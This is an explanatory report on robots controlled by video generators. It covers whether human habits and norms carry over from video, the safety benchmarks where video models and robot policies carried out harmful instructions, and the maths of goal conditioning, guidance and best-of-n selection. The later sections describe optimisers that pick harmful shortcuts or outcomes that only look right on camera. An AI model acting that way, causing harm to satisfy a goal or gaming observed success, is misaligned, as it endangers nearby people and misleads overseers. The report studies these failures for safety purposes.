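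Most film has no keyboard in it, and a person walking down a street has no list of actions at all. The writer Gwern Branwen therefore offered a procedure in the comments that requires only a list of actions the agent can take. Prompt the generator with a goal, such as a very skilled player creating a diamond, and sample the next frame, o′. Then, for each action a on the list, add to the prompt that the player does a, and sample another frame, o′(a). The agent takes the action whose frame is closest to the first one:

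a* = argmin d(o′, o′(a)),

where d could be a difference in pixels or in learned features. If two actions lead to the same next frame, continue both videos until they differ.

Branwen admits that this is very inefficient. Each move requires one sample plus one more for every action on the list, and 20 keys that can each be up or down allow more than a million combinations. But the procedure recovers the imagined player's actions without a trained IDM.

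A robot version would need a generator that responds to motor commands, such as an interactive world model, because ordinary captions don't specify movements like "turn the third joint by two degrees". It would then work almost exactly like the planner that Finn and Levine used in 2016, which considered many actions, predicted the result of each and picked the one closest to a target. Their target was the outcome a user wanted, whereas Branwen's is the model's own prediction of what a skilled player would do next. So a system that searches through thousands of actions can still be an imitator, depending on its target.

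One commenter on *OpenAI’s Sora is an agent* doubts that any of this deserves the word "agent". The commenter argues that safety depends on whether a system considers possible actions and chooses among them by their expected consequences, relying as little as possible on what people would do. Sora was trained only to predict, so the commenter expected it to have learned little of this, and pointed to language models that failed to win easy but unusual chess positions. That evidence is from 2024 and only loosely supports the conclusion. A network trained only to predict could still learn to compare outcomes, because predicting a player who plans well may require working out the plan.

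Another commenter asked what the house-building Sora would do once the local wood ran out. The reply was that it might move on or plant trees, because players presumably do so in the footage. In that case it would act as if it wanted a house without comparing possible futures, and it would be most likely to fail in situations where the footage had no example.

### From a filmed person to a motor command

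Between Ahmed on film and a robot in a queue there are five links, and imitation can fail at each.

| Link | Imitation holds if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Person to film | film shows what people ordinarily do | Byrnes's caveat about text; extending it to film is inference |
| Film to predicted video | the model generates one likely future | experiments on world action models (WAMs); reading them as evidence about imitation is inference |
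| Person to robot | the model shows the robot acting as a person would | inference |
| Video to commands | the IDM can reproduce the motion with this body | experiments on IDMs; their place in Byrnes's argument is inference |
| Commands to next scene | the scene stays like those on film | inference |

Film is a biased record of human conduct. Byrnes makes the same point about text, much of which is fiction. Film may be more biased than text against dull, considerate behaviour such as waiting in line, because editors cut it out. A model could be trained on thousands of scenes at ice cream kiosks in which the main character is served at once.

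Even inside the video model, an accurate prediction may not imitate anything a person would do. Unlike a language model, which has to output one word or another, a video network can output a blend of several futures, as in Simple-WAM, and the blend may be the most accurate prediction available. But a person picking up a mug might reach for its handle or its rim, never for a point halfway between them, so another part of the system has to select one future.

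The weakest link may be the substitution of a robot for the person. The camera frame that the generator receives usually shows a robot, and an ideal predictor would continue it the way footage of robots continues. Robots on film behave as teleoperators and scripts made them behave. A habit that only people show can reach the robot only if the network treats a robot in a kitchen as somewhat like a person in a kitchen. A crude model of this gives human footage a weight w:

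p(handle | robot in frame) = w × p(handle | people) + (1 − w) × p(handle | robots on film).

If people take the handle 90% of the time, robots on film take it 50% of the time, and w is 0.3, then the generated robot takes it 62% of the time. If w is 0, the generated robot takes it 50% of the time, and the human preference has no effect.

Developers who want to keep human habits face a trade-off. Robot footage teaches the network how robots differ from people, so more of it could lower w. But generators need that footage, as Mi and colleagues found when their robot failed every attempt with the standard version of Wan. The training that makes clips possible for a robot to follow may also remove human habits from them, unless the robot data shows the same habits.

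Some systems switch from a human body to a robot's only after generating the video. The generator shows a human hand, and TC-IDM converts the hand's pose into positions for a robot's fingers. The video can then show only a human body, but the conversion has to account for the difference between the two bodies.

At the fourth link, an IDM translates the movement in a video into motor commands for the robot. Byrnes says there is no straightforward translation from seeing an act to one's own motor commands, which would seem to rule out a robot that imitates people by watching them, but he is describing brains. He mentions a film frame that Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt showed when they asked which actions were being performed in it. The frame doesn't show the actor's muscle commands, but an IDM has an easier problem than recovering those. It only has to find the commands that would make this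 robot move like the robot in the clip, which it can learn from the robot's own movements.

The translation is also mechanical. The IDM doesn't evaluate whether the queue is worth joining, and no step between the prediction and the wheels requires a desire to imitate anyone. By Byrnes's own criterion, then, a robot that acts out a generated clip is imitating, just as the language model is. It imitates the robot in the clip, and whether that amounts to imitating people depends on the three earlier links.

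Translating predictions into actions is trivial and error-free for language models, but not for robots. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) misses anything the video doesn't show, such as grip force. The robot also needs a body that can make the movement, and a two-fingered gripper can't put four fingers through a handle. A commenter on *OpenAI's Sora is an agent* wrote, "I can watch someone skiing but that doesn't mean that I can ski."

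The IDM also determines which part of the prediction turns into behaviour. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the pseudonymous writer janus's definition of "simulator", which covers any model trained to predict its data, including pixels and game states. By this definition, a video generator simulates Ahmed, the kiosk and a waterfall with the same network, but the robot enacts only the motion of its own body. Suppose the clip shows a kind stranger buying an ice cream and putting it in the robot's gripper, because the model predicts this as the likeliest way for the robot to get one. The IDM will have the robot stand still with its gripper open, even if no stranger comes.

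The last link depends on how the world responds to the robot. People in a queue may treat a robot differently from Ahmed, for instance by stepping around it, and film of human queues shows little about what to do then. Small errors also take the robot into scenes that nobody filmed, where its next clip depends more on the network's extrapolation and less on any person's example.

If a WAM's actions don't depend on the video, the video's influence ends before the IDM's stage, and the robot copies its teleoperators instead. This is behaviour cloning, which is also output-space imitation because the system carries out its prediction of the commands a teleoperator would have given. For example, if a teleoperator had steered the robot to the front of every queue to save time, the robot would have learned to push in.

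## Which human habits and norms carry over from the video data?

The human prior has several parts, and a robot could pick up some of them without the others. For example, a woman carrying a full mug of hot tea holds it by the handle, which is a way of moving. She keeps it upright and puts it down on a table because she knows what mugs are for and how people serve tea. She walks around a toddler instead of passing the mug over his head, which is an everyday norm of care around people. She would refuse to throw the tea at someone, which is a matter of moral values.

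There is good evidence that robots learn about tasks from video, and some evidence that they learn rough movements. Nobody seems to have tested whether video-based policies follow everyday norms, and the few tests with harmful instructions have found little sign of refusal.

### Ways of moving and grasping

In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT, Berkeley and Harvard further trained a 14-billion-parameter Wan model on 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling objects. Given a photo of a door and an instruction to open it, the resulting planner, LVP, generates a video of a human hand turning the handle. Other software reconstructs the hand's 3D pose, finds matching joint angles for the robot's fingers, and solves for the arm motion that moves the wrist along the same path. The robot therefore attempts whatever grasp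 the generated hand uses.

To test the generator, volunteers photographed their own surroundings, with a hand in the picture, and proposed tasks such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape. Each model generated four videos for each of the 100 tasks that remained after filtering, and annotators judged the videos.

| Videos in which | Wan 2.1 | LVP |
|---|---|---|
| the hand touches the right object in the right place | 83.9% | 87.3% |
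| the hand completes the task | 39.3% | 59.3% |
| the hand completes it with no visible flaws | 20.5% | 44.0% |

The standard Wan model was almost as good as LVP at putting the hand in the right place. General video seems to teach a generator where people touch things, and LVP's extra training mainly taught it to complete the task.

On a real robot with five-fingered hands, LVP succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts at eight tasks, including 8 of 10 at wiping a table and 2 of 5 at tearing tape. On an arm with a two-fingered gripper, it succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts at other tasks, compared with 5 for π0 and none for OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model (VLA). Chen and colleagues counted successes but did not measure whether the robot held things the way people usually do.

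More human video can improve some parts of a robot's predicted movement more than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA and a world action model (WAM) on a fixed amount of robot data plus between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person human video. Using all the human video instead of 1% cut the error in predicted wrist position by about a fifth on recordings of a real two-handed robot. In a simulated kitchen, the error fell by 15% for the VLA and 10% for the WAM. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently. A robot trained this way might learn from people to reach toward the mug's handle, but not how to curl its fingers through it.

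The test compares predictions with recordings of teleoperated or simulated robots, so a prediction that is more humanlike than the recorded movement counts as an error. It therefore measures how much human video helps a model predict robot behaviour, not how humanlike the model's own behaviour is.

Many roboticists would rather remove human style than keep it. In *EgoWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) list it with body shape and head movement among the things robots should not copy. They trained a two-armed robot on its own demonstrations and on first-person human video. When the policy learned only hand movements from the human video, the robot often performed worse because it attempted human-like motions that its arms could not execute. The human video helped much more when the network also had to predict how the scene would change.

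Results depended heavily on what the model predicted. On three tasks (putting a cup on a saucer, folding a T-shirt and bagging groceries), predicting pixels helped little. Predicting learned image features improved results with new objects and scenes by up to four times, and predicting the motion of points in three dimensions improved results in familiar settings by 20–30%. Both targets discard much of what the hand looks like and keep what happens to the object. Li, Yin and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, so their robot learns what an action does more than how it is performed.

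A general video model can have such a strong prior toward human bodies that it replaces the robot's body with a human one. In pilot tests for the safety benchmark *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave video models a picture of a robot arm and an instruction. Two of the models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, often generated a human hand doing the task instead of the arm. Starting every instruction with "use the robotic arm to" substantially reduced the problem.

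### What objects are for and how tasks go

Some of the best evidence about task knowledge comes from 1X's tests of its own humanoid home robot, NEO (1X, 2026). The company controls NEO with what it calls a world model, which in this report's terms is a video generator with an inverse dynamics model (IDM).

1X started with a 14-billion-parameter video model trained on web video. It then trained the model on 900 hours of first-person video of people, after which the model could generate videos of general manipulation but was poor at showing NEO doing it. Finally, 1X trained the model on 70 hours of robot data so that it learned NEO's appearance and movements. 1X trained the inverse dynamics model separately on 400 hours of robot data, including random motions. This model takes pairs of frames that are eight frames apart.

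Nearly all the segments in the 70 hours show picking (69.4%) or placing (29.3%), so if NEO can iron a shirt, it must have learned what ironing looks like from other data.

1X had its NEO robot attempt eight tasks 30 times each. Only one task, grabbing a bag of chips, resembled the robot data. NEO had some success at unfamiliar tasks such as steaming a shirt and opening a sliding door, but pouring and drawing remained difficult. 1X also shows clips of NEO using two hands together and interacting with people. Neither appears in the robot data, so the company infers that these abilities came from video of people. The inference is reasonable, but 1X gives no success rates for these abilities, so the clips show only that NEO can sometimes perform them.

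A comparison of three versions is more informative. One had the full training, another lacked the 900 hours of human video, and a third lacked both the human video and the detailed captions 1X generated for its clips. All three did about equally well at grabbing chips. Only the full version ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, and the other two misinterpreted the instruction. The first two versions had the same kind of captions, so the human video probably made the difference. It seems to have taught the model what activity "scrub" refers to, more than how to move.

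This is one task, though, and it was the hardest for all three versions. 1X ran the tests unblinded, so the staff could know which version they were testing, and it did not control for how it selected each version's checkpoint (the saved state of the network). It also didn't test a version with human video but without the detailed captions, so it is unclear whether the human video alone would have helped.

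People also judged videos that the three versions generated from three sets of 500 starting images and prompts. Detailed captions raised the acceptance rate in every set. Human video raised it for new tasks and for unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, but not for familiar tasks, where 1X suspects the human video diluted the robot data.

The robot almost never succeeds when the generated video is bad. Given a prompt to pull out a tissue, the generator sometimes showed NEO picking up the whole box. Generating eight videos and executing the best one raised success on this task from 30% to 45%. 1X does not give the number of attempts, but both figures are consistent with 20, which would mean nine successes instead of six. All of 1X's other results used a single video per attempt.

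Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, but with video of robots instead of people. They trained Stable Video Diffusion, an open video generator, on footage of a simulated robot doing 24 kitchen tasks. They then froze it and trained a small network to predict actions from its internal features, using action labels for only 12 of the tasks.

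With labels for only 12 of the 24 tasks, the robot could still do many of the other 12, while an ordinary policy trained on the same labels could do very few of them. Results varied widely by task. Moving an object from the counter to the stove succeeded 52% of the time, nearly as often as when all 24 tasks had labels (58%). Opening a double door succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 96% when all 24 had labels.

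Liang and colleagues conclude that the video generator is the policy and the small network is mostly an interface. Their results support this, but the behaviour the generator passed on came from robot footage. General video alone gave this robot very little it could use. When they used the generator without training it on robot footage, average success with all the action labels was 9%, compared with 63% when they included that training.

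VLAs trained on human data show similar results. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), human data helped more on every task as the earlier training became more varied. In one task with eggs, more varied training alone didn't enable the robot to do a new version of the task, but adding human video of that version improved the robot's performance considerably. *EgoVLA* (2025) also reports gains from human video, but its policy could not control a robot until it had trained on a moderate amount of robot data.

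The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes the field as moving towards robots that learn dexterous skills mainly from human video, with a small amount of robot data added. That may be right, but the gains so far are modest. In Yuan and colleagues' study, using all the human video instead of 1% raised success in simulation from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the WAM. That is 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts, and either gain, taken alone, could be due to chance.

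### Care around people

No published test seems to measure whether a video-based policy gives a person more room than it gives a chair, waits its turn, or hands over scissors handle first. 1X's clips of NEO with people come closest. They show that NEO can do a task with a person, but 1X did not measure how considerately it did so.

One reason for the gap is that these systems are slow. NEO's generator takes 11 seconds to produce five seconds of video, and the IDM takes another second. LVP takes several minutes to produce a plan, then executes it without using new observations. Neither can respond to a toddler who steps into the robot's path partway through a plan. Yilun Du, a Harvard researcher who worked on both LVP and UniPi, acknowledges in John's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (2026) that many of LVP's tasks were done in fairly static surroundings.

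The nearest evidence comes from a VLA that steers a moving robot. *Act on What You See* (2026) tests whether the robot gives a person more space than an object of the same shape in the same scene. The policy scored 52.8% before training aimed at social behaviour and 96.0% afterwards. It scored 36.0% after training that only taught it to anticipate collisions. A version with both kinds of training scored 93.0% and gave people an average of 4.5 centimetres more room than objects, a difference a pedestrian might not notice.

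Avoiding collisions and being considerate were therefore separate skills, and the second needed its own training. This result may not extend to video generators. People in videos often walk around each other, so the training data contains many examples of the norm, and the robot could follow it by acting out a typical clip. But, as with the queue for ice cream, this works only if the generator treats the robot somewhat like a person.

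### Moral values and refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues tested seven video models on 1,207 pairs of images and instructions. In 101 of the pairs, the instruction was for a robot to damage its surroundings or attack people. No robot carried out the actions in the generated videos. People rated a sample of the videos from 1 to 5 on how well each avoided the harm.

| Videos rated 1 or 2 (little or no avoidance) | Kling 2.6 | Veo 3.1 Fast |
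|---|---|---|
| Damage to surroundings | 90% | 50% |
| Attacks on people | 80% | 30% |

Each category had only ten prompts, so the percentages are rough. Kling was also the best of the seven models at following ordinary instructions. In one of its videos, the robot grips a racket much as a person would and swings it at someone nearby. The model reproduced the human grip without the restraint that would stop most people from doing this.

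One would expect this from the training data. Captions describe what happens in a clip, so a caption about hitting someone usually accompanies a clip of someone being hit and rarely, if ever, a clip of a person refusing to do it. An accurate video model that receives the instruction as a caption should therefore show the attack, even if attacks are rare in the footage overall.

In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 policies that output actions. They edited real robot images to add hazards, such as a knife near a hand or an appliance beside a full sink, and paired the images with instructions that would lead to harm. A policy passed only if it produced almost no movement. The WAMs DreamZero, Cosmos Policy, LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM failed every time, as did most of the VLAs.

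The criterion is very strict, since even moving the arm away from the hand would count as unsafe. Policies learn from recordings in which the robot is nearly always doing something, so they would probably fail on harmless scenes too. The result shows that these policies have not learned to refuse, but not that they would hurt anyone.

Policies can be trained to refuse. Yin and colleagues taught one policy, WoG, to stay still in 6,000 hazardous scenes, and its failure rate fell from 98.9% to 9.7%. But its average score on one set of harmless tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%.

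Vision-language-action models (VLAs) on real hardware carry skills over from safe tasks to dangerous ones. *HazardArena* (2026) reports that π0, after training only on safe tasks, completed matching unsafe instructions 39.6% of the time, nearly as often as the safe ones (46.0%). The unsafe instructions included a dangerous version of handing something to a baby. Adding examples of refusal cut unsafe completions to 0.4% without reducing success on the safe tasks.

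A language model's values may not carry over to a robot through the words of the instruction. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tests language models that control a robot directly, without a video generator. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the requests as text refused none of them in 201 trials on a real robot. Only one of the tasks was directly harmful. The instruction was to stab something next to a piece of bread, and the object there was a doll. Refusals of more blatant requests may therefore be harder to lose.

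Mei and colleagues write that safeguards for video generation are far less developed than those for language models, and that existing benchmarks test for content such as crime or hate, which is only some of what a robot should avoid.

### Which humans is the robot copying?

Several groups of people influence a video-based robot, and most experiments change more than one source at a time.

| Source | Whose behaviour or judgement it contains | What it could pass on |
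|---|---|---|
| Internet video | people who film or appear in videos, including actors | scenes, tasks, some visible norms |
| First-person video | people who wear a camera while they use their hands | paths of the hand, steps of a task |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | operators steering a robot | grasps, pace and caution that suit the robot |
| Captions | annotators, and increasingly AI models | which details of an action get a name |
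| Text encoder | people who wrote the text it learned from | the meaning of words such as "gently" |

The text encoder turns an instruction into numbers for the video model. LVP uses one trained on text in many languages. If a robot moves more slowly when someone tells it to be careful, the encoder has supplied part of the meaning of "careful", but the video model can only generate the kinds of careful behavior it has learned.

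Captions connect the behavior in a video with a request. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their detailed captions with two words, a verb and an object, both of their models became worse at predicting robot movements. Short captions could have a similar effect on norms. If a clip of a nurse helping a patient to drink has the caption "lift cup", the caption does little to help the model connect her patience with the request.

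LVP shows how mixed the sources can be. Robots appear in about 77% of its clips, going by the counts for each dataset. Its developers sped up the robot footage to match the time a person would take, so part of LVP's human pace comes from editing. They also used Google's Gemini to help select clips from the web and to write many of the captions, so the data partly reflects a language model's judgement about what matters in an action. LVP also started from Wan, a model already trained on a great deal of other video.

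The categories also overlap. For their tests on a real arm, Liang and colleagues recorded people doing tasks while holding a robot's gripper. These recordings have a person's timing and force, but only grasps that work with two metal fingers.

### What the camera misses

Video shows what people did but rarely why. A man who puts down a knife before turning to his daughter is being careful, but a model could learn only that people put knives down when they finish chopping. If a child ran in before the chopping was finished, the man would still put the knife down first, but a robot using that model might turn to her holding it.

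Disapproval is also hard to see. Most people follow everyday norms most of the time, so videos contain few violations. People who do object may do so with a remark or a look, or only after the camera has stopped. LVP trains on three-second clips, which can show someone taking a mug but are often too short to show that its owner, a colleague, was annoyed.

Households rarely film some of the situations in which a home robot might need good norms, such as helping an elderly parent to the toilet or dealing with a drunk guest. The robot would have to extrapolate from more public situations.

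People film weddings, pranks, stunts and a lot of fiction. It is hard to say how much this distorts the training data, because there seems to be no published audit of how much robot training video is staged.

Filters remove some of this material and introduce other gaps. Chen and colleagues kept 196,000 clips from Panda-70M, a collection of about 70 million web clips, which is less than 0.3%. They excluded clips whose captions mentioned cartoons or video games, though scenes with live actors could still pass. They kept only clips with one to four people in view, so a long queue would have been dropped. They also required visible hand movement, which tends to exclude clips of people being polite by doing nothing.

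First-person video probably has less fiction, since it mostly shows people handling ordinary objects. But the people wearing the cameras know they are recording, and the footage doesn't show their faces.

### Does a robot need better values than a chatbot?

Arguably, an AI needs better values to act in the physical world than to write text. A chatbot whose preferences differ slightly from ours can only write, and someone will usually read the text before anything happens. A robot with the same preferences can choose from far more actions, and even if it understands the world accurately, some of those actions will suit its preferences but not ours. For example, an AI that cares a little too much about tidy floors might give fussy advice in a chat, but in a house it might throw away a child's half-built model railway.

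An AI that picks the option it rates highest tends to pick one it has overrated, and this error grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good, but the AI's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it will overrate its choice by an average of about 1.5 points with 10 options and 3.2 points with 1,000. Judging outcomes by how they look on camera may add to the problem, since the AI could choose something that only looks like what people want.

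One reply is that a robot doesn't need good values of its own if it follows instructions and accepts correction. Training it to do this may be much easier than teaching it everything people care about. But the same would be true of a chatbot, so the reply lowers the standard for both. It doesn't show that the standard is as low for robots as for chatbots.

Another reply is that many systems don't maximise anything. A program that recognises handwritten digits needs no values to be safe. A robot that acts out one typical clip doesn't maximise anything either, so the argument applies to it only weakly. It applies more strongly to a planner. A robot that generates eight clips and executes the best one is slightly closer to a planner, so the standard for "best" matters.

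I find the reply about instructions less reassuring for video-based robots than it might be for others. Of the seven models, Kling followed ordinary instructions best, and it also tended to depict the harm when an instruction was harmful. An obedient robot may suit its owner, but other people in the room also depend on it to have some standards of its own.

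## When does conditioning on a goal keep the human prior, and when does it remove it?

A video generator uses its training data to fill in whatever an instruction leaves unspecified, and a stricter goal leaves less to fill in. If a mug has to reach the shelf within two seconds, few of the ways people carry mugs are fast enough. Probability theory gives the exact effect of conditioning an ideal model on a goal, but real systems deviate from this ideal in several known ways.

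### Bayes' rule for videos

Let p(v) be the probability that a generator gives to a video v before anyone states a goal, and let p(g | v) be the probability that v meets the goal g. Their product is the probability of getting v and meeting the goal. Dividing it by P(g), the share of all generated videos that meet the goal, gives Bayes' rule:

p(v | g) = p(v) × p(g | v) / P(g).

P(g) is the same for every video, so p(v | g) ∝ p(v) × p(g | v). The human prior is part of p(v). Conditioning reweights the videos that the model already considers possible and never adds new ones. For any two videos,

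p(v₁ | g) / p(v₂ | g) = [p(v₁) / p(v₂)] × [p(g | v₁) / p(g | v₂)].

Suppose the model generates the handle grasp four times as often as the rim grasp. If both are equally likely to meet the goal, conditioning on the goal leaves the ratio at 4:1, however rare success is. If the rim grasp is ten times as likely to meet it, the handle's share falls from 80% to 29%. Conditioning on a goal therefore weakens or removes the human habits that make success less likely and keeps the others.

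Now suppose the robot has to move the mug to a shelf, with a plate in the way. In a careful clip, the arm carries the mug around the plate. In a hurried clip, it rushes past the plate. In a clip of the harmful shortcut, it knocks the plate to the floor to clear a straight path. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of clip | Share before any goal | Chance of finishing within five seconds | Chance of finishing within two seconds |
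|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 30% | 1% | 0 |
| Hurried success | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Harmful shortcut | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Failure | 64.99% | 0 | 0 |

For the five-second goal, the careful clips contribute 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003, the hurried ones 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the shortcut 0.0001. These add up to P(g) = 0.0131, and dividing each contribution by P(g) gives the new shares.

| Goal | P(g) | Careful | Hurried | Shortcut | Shift |
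|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 35.01% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.03% | 1.05 nats |
| Success within five seconds | 1.31% | 22.9% | 76.3% | 0.8% | 4.3 nats |
| Success within two seconds | 0.015% | 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 8.8 nats |

Conditioning only on success removes the failures and leaves the ratio of careful to hurried clips at 6:1. With a five-second limit, most clips show hurrying, which is still something people do. With a two-second limit, a motion that previously made up one clip in 10,000 makes up two thirds of them.

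The last column gives the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. A finished clip either meets the goal or doesn't, so the probability of every clip that meets it rises by the same factor, 1/P(g), and the divergence is −ln P(g). The rarer the goal, the more the distribution changes. No clip's probability can rise by more than this factor, which is 2.9 for the first goal, 76 for the second and about 6,700 for the third. The shortcut always succeeds, so its probability rises by the full factor under each goal.

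But the number of nats doesn't measure harm. If the operator also requires the plate to stay on the counter, only the fastest hurried clips meet the two-second goal. The shift rises from 8.8 to 9.9 nats, but the shortcut disappears.

### Text, pictures and scores

The form in which an operator states a goal affects which videos it selects. For a text goal g, p(g | v) is roughly the chance that someone would caption video v that way. "Quickly" is a fairly mild condition because it selects clips that captioners called quick, and most of those show ordinary hurrying. Few captioners would mention that an arm left a plate where it was.

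Conditioning on a goal image selects clips that end in that image, by any route. If the image shows the mug on the shelf but not the floor, a clip where the robot knocks the plate down matches the goal as well as one where it goes around the plate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn, et al., 2023) explains more generally that an operator can condition a predictive model only on what a camera would show, never directly on the facts. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but the picture would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens.

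A decision transformer is a policy trained to predict actions from a target score, a number that developers attach to each training recording, such as the reward it earned. An operator can therefore ask for a particular level of performance. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the operator can ask for a good run without asking for the best one imaginable. But the operator can also easily ask for a score that no recording reached, and then the data contain no example of how to achieve it.

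### Guidance strengthens the goal

Developers rarely leave the condition at its ordinary weight. Guidance multiplies the goal's effect on each denoising step by w. The usual account is that it samples from

p_w(v | g) ∝ p(v) × p(g | v)^w.

Applied to finished clips that either meet the deadline or miss it, the power would change nothing, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. It matters earlier in the process, when the array is still so noisy that a network might tell a hurried clip from a careful one but not whether it will finish in time. The chances are then fractions. Applying the power to the chances for each kind of clip, with the five-second goal and w = 3, gives

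- careful: 0.30 × 0.01³ = 0.0000003
- hurried: 0.05 × 0.20³ = 0.0004
- shortcut: 0.0001 × 1³ = 0.0001.

For the same operator request, the shortcut now makes up 20% of the total, compared with 0.8% without guidance, and careful clips almost disappear.

Real samplers only approximate this formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain that guidance applies the power separately at each noise level, while the formula applies it to clean data and then adds noise, which gives a different distribution. In a one-dimensional case that they solve exactly, the formula predicts a variance of 0.50 at w = 3, but a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces only 0.39, and a deterministic one only 0.25. *What does guidance do?* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion informally.

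The newest analysis, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), finds a different kind of departure. It assumes that the unconditional model captures the data only coarsely, as a single smooth hump, while the conditional model captures the separate clusters. Guidance then pushes each cluster away from the overall average. At w = 3, a cluster 3 units from the average moves out towards 9. Samples also crowd towards the output that the model would produce from a starting noise of zero. The paper reports both effects in large image generators.

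The researchers did not test video generators, but if these behave the same way, a guided clip could show an arm moving faster than in any training video, which exact conditioning could never do. The 20% in the example therefore illustrates the direction of the effect and is not a forecast.

Roboticists still have a good reason to use guidance. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on tasks learned from recorded data, performance rose reliably with the guidance weight.

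### Rewards and the best of several clips

A reward r(v) grades videos instead of sorting them into those that meet the goal and those that don't. Reward tilting gives each video the probability

p_β(v) = p(v) × exp(r(v)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets how much the prior counts. Suppose a failure earns 0, a careful success 1, a hurried success 2 and the shortcut, as the fastest, 3.

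| β | Failure | Careful | Hurried | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 44.4% | 20.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 3.0% | 74.7% | 22.2% |
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | 2.2% | 97.8% |

As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the clip with the highest reward, however rare it was, provided the model gave it a nonzero probability. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can weaken the prior's influence by changing the units of the reward.

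*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls the limiting case distribution collapse. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has the same optimum, since it maximises average reward and gains nothing from variety. The paper stresses that even a reward that perfectly matched human preferences wouldn't prevent the collapse, because the optimal model would still produce only the top-scoring output.

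Guidance and Bayes' rule are both special cases of tilting. If the reward r is ln p(g | v), then exp(r/β) is p(g | v) raised to the power 1/β. Setting β = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and β = 1/3 gives guidance with w = 3.

A simpler method is to generate n clips and execute the one with the highest score. To see how far this moves the distribution, rank all possible clips by score, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random clip is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and if no clips tie, the KL divergence is

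∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as an upper bound. For n = 8, as in 1X's best-of-eight test, the bound is 1.2 nats. The shift is smaller when clips can tie on score. In the mug example, if the score only records success or failure, choosing from eight clips raises success from 35% to 97%, with a shift of 0.9 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) estimates the actual shift from the winning output's probability.

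Even a scorer that always ranks the shortcut highest can select it only if at least one of the eight clips shows it, which happens 0.08% of the time. With 10,000 clips, at least one would show it 63% of the time.

These limits apply to a single choice. If a robot picks the best of eight clips at each of ten replans, its behavior can shift by up to 12 nats in total, and an unlikely sequence of movements could become up to a billion times as likely. The shift does not add up this way when the robot conditions on the same final outcome at every replan, because a good start already makes that outcome likely.

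### Success by luck

A clip in which the mug reaches the shelf in time shows the right arm movement, which is the only part the robot can copy. The clip also shows everything else going well, such as the mug not slipping and nobody stepping in front of the arm.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a gambling game that has three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 in half of games but loses 2.5 on average. In the training data, players choose each action equally often. Of the games that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used that gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies this mixture and averages −0.17. More data won't help, because the model has learned the conditional distribution correctly, and that distribution leaves out the games where the gamble lost.

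Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that someone reached it reveals nothing extra about how the world responded to their actions. Total rewards and final states usually don't meet this condition, so this limit applies to both target scores and goal images.

The five-second goal shows how large the gap can be. If fast hurried clips differ from slow ones only in how the arm moves, the robot can copy the fast movement and finish in time. If the difference is pure luck, each kind of movement keeps its original chance of success, and the robot finishes in time 16% of the time (0.229 × 1% + 0.763 × 20% + 0.008 × 100%), although every clip it follows shows success. Guidance at w = 3 would raise this to 36%, but more than half of those successes would come from knocking the plate down. A developer who measured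 only success would conclude that guidance had improved the robot.

Success can depend partly on luck, including what people in the scene happen to do. If a toddler is standing near the robot's path, a generator conditioned on success will tend to show him staying where he is, even if the same generator would often show him running across when not given the goal. The robot then moves as if he will stay there. If he runs, replanning helps only if the arm can still stop in time.

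Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups the recordings so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict how the world will respond, and conditions on each group's average reward. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised scores from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. ESPER needs recordings of failures as well as successes, and failures may be hard to find in web video because people are more likely to post successes.

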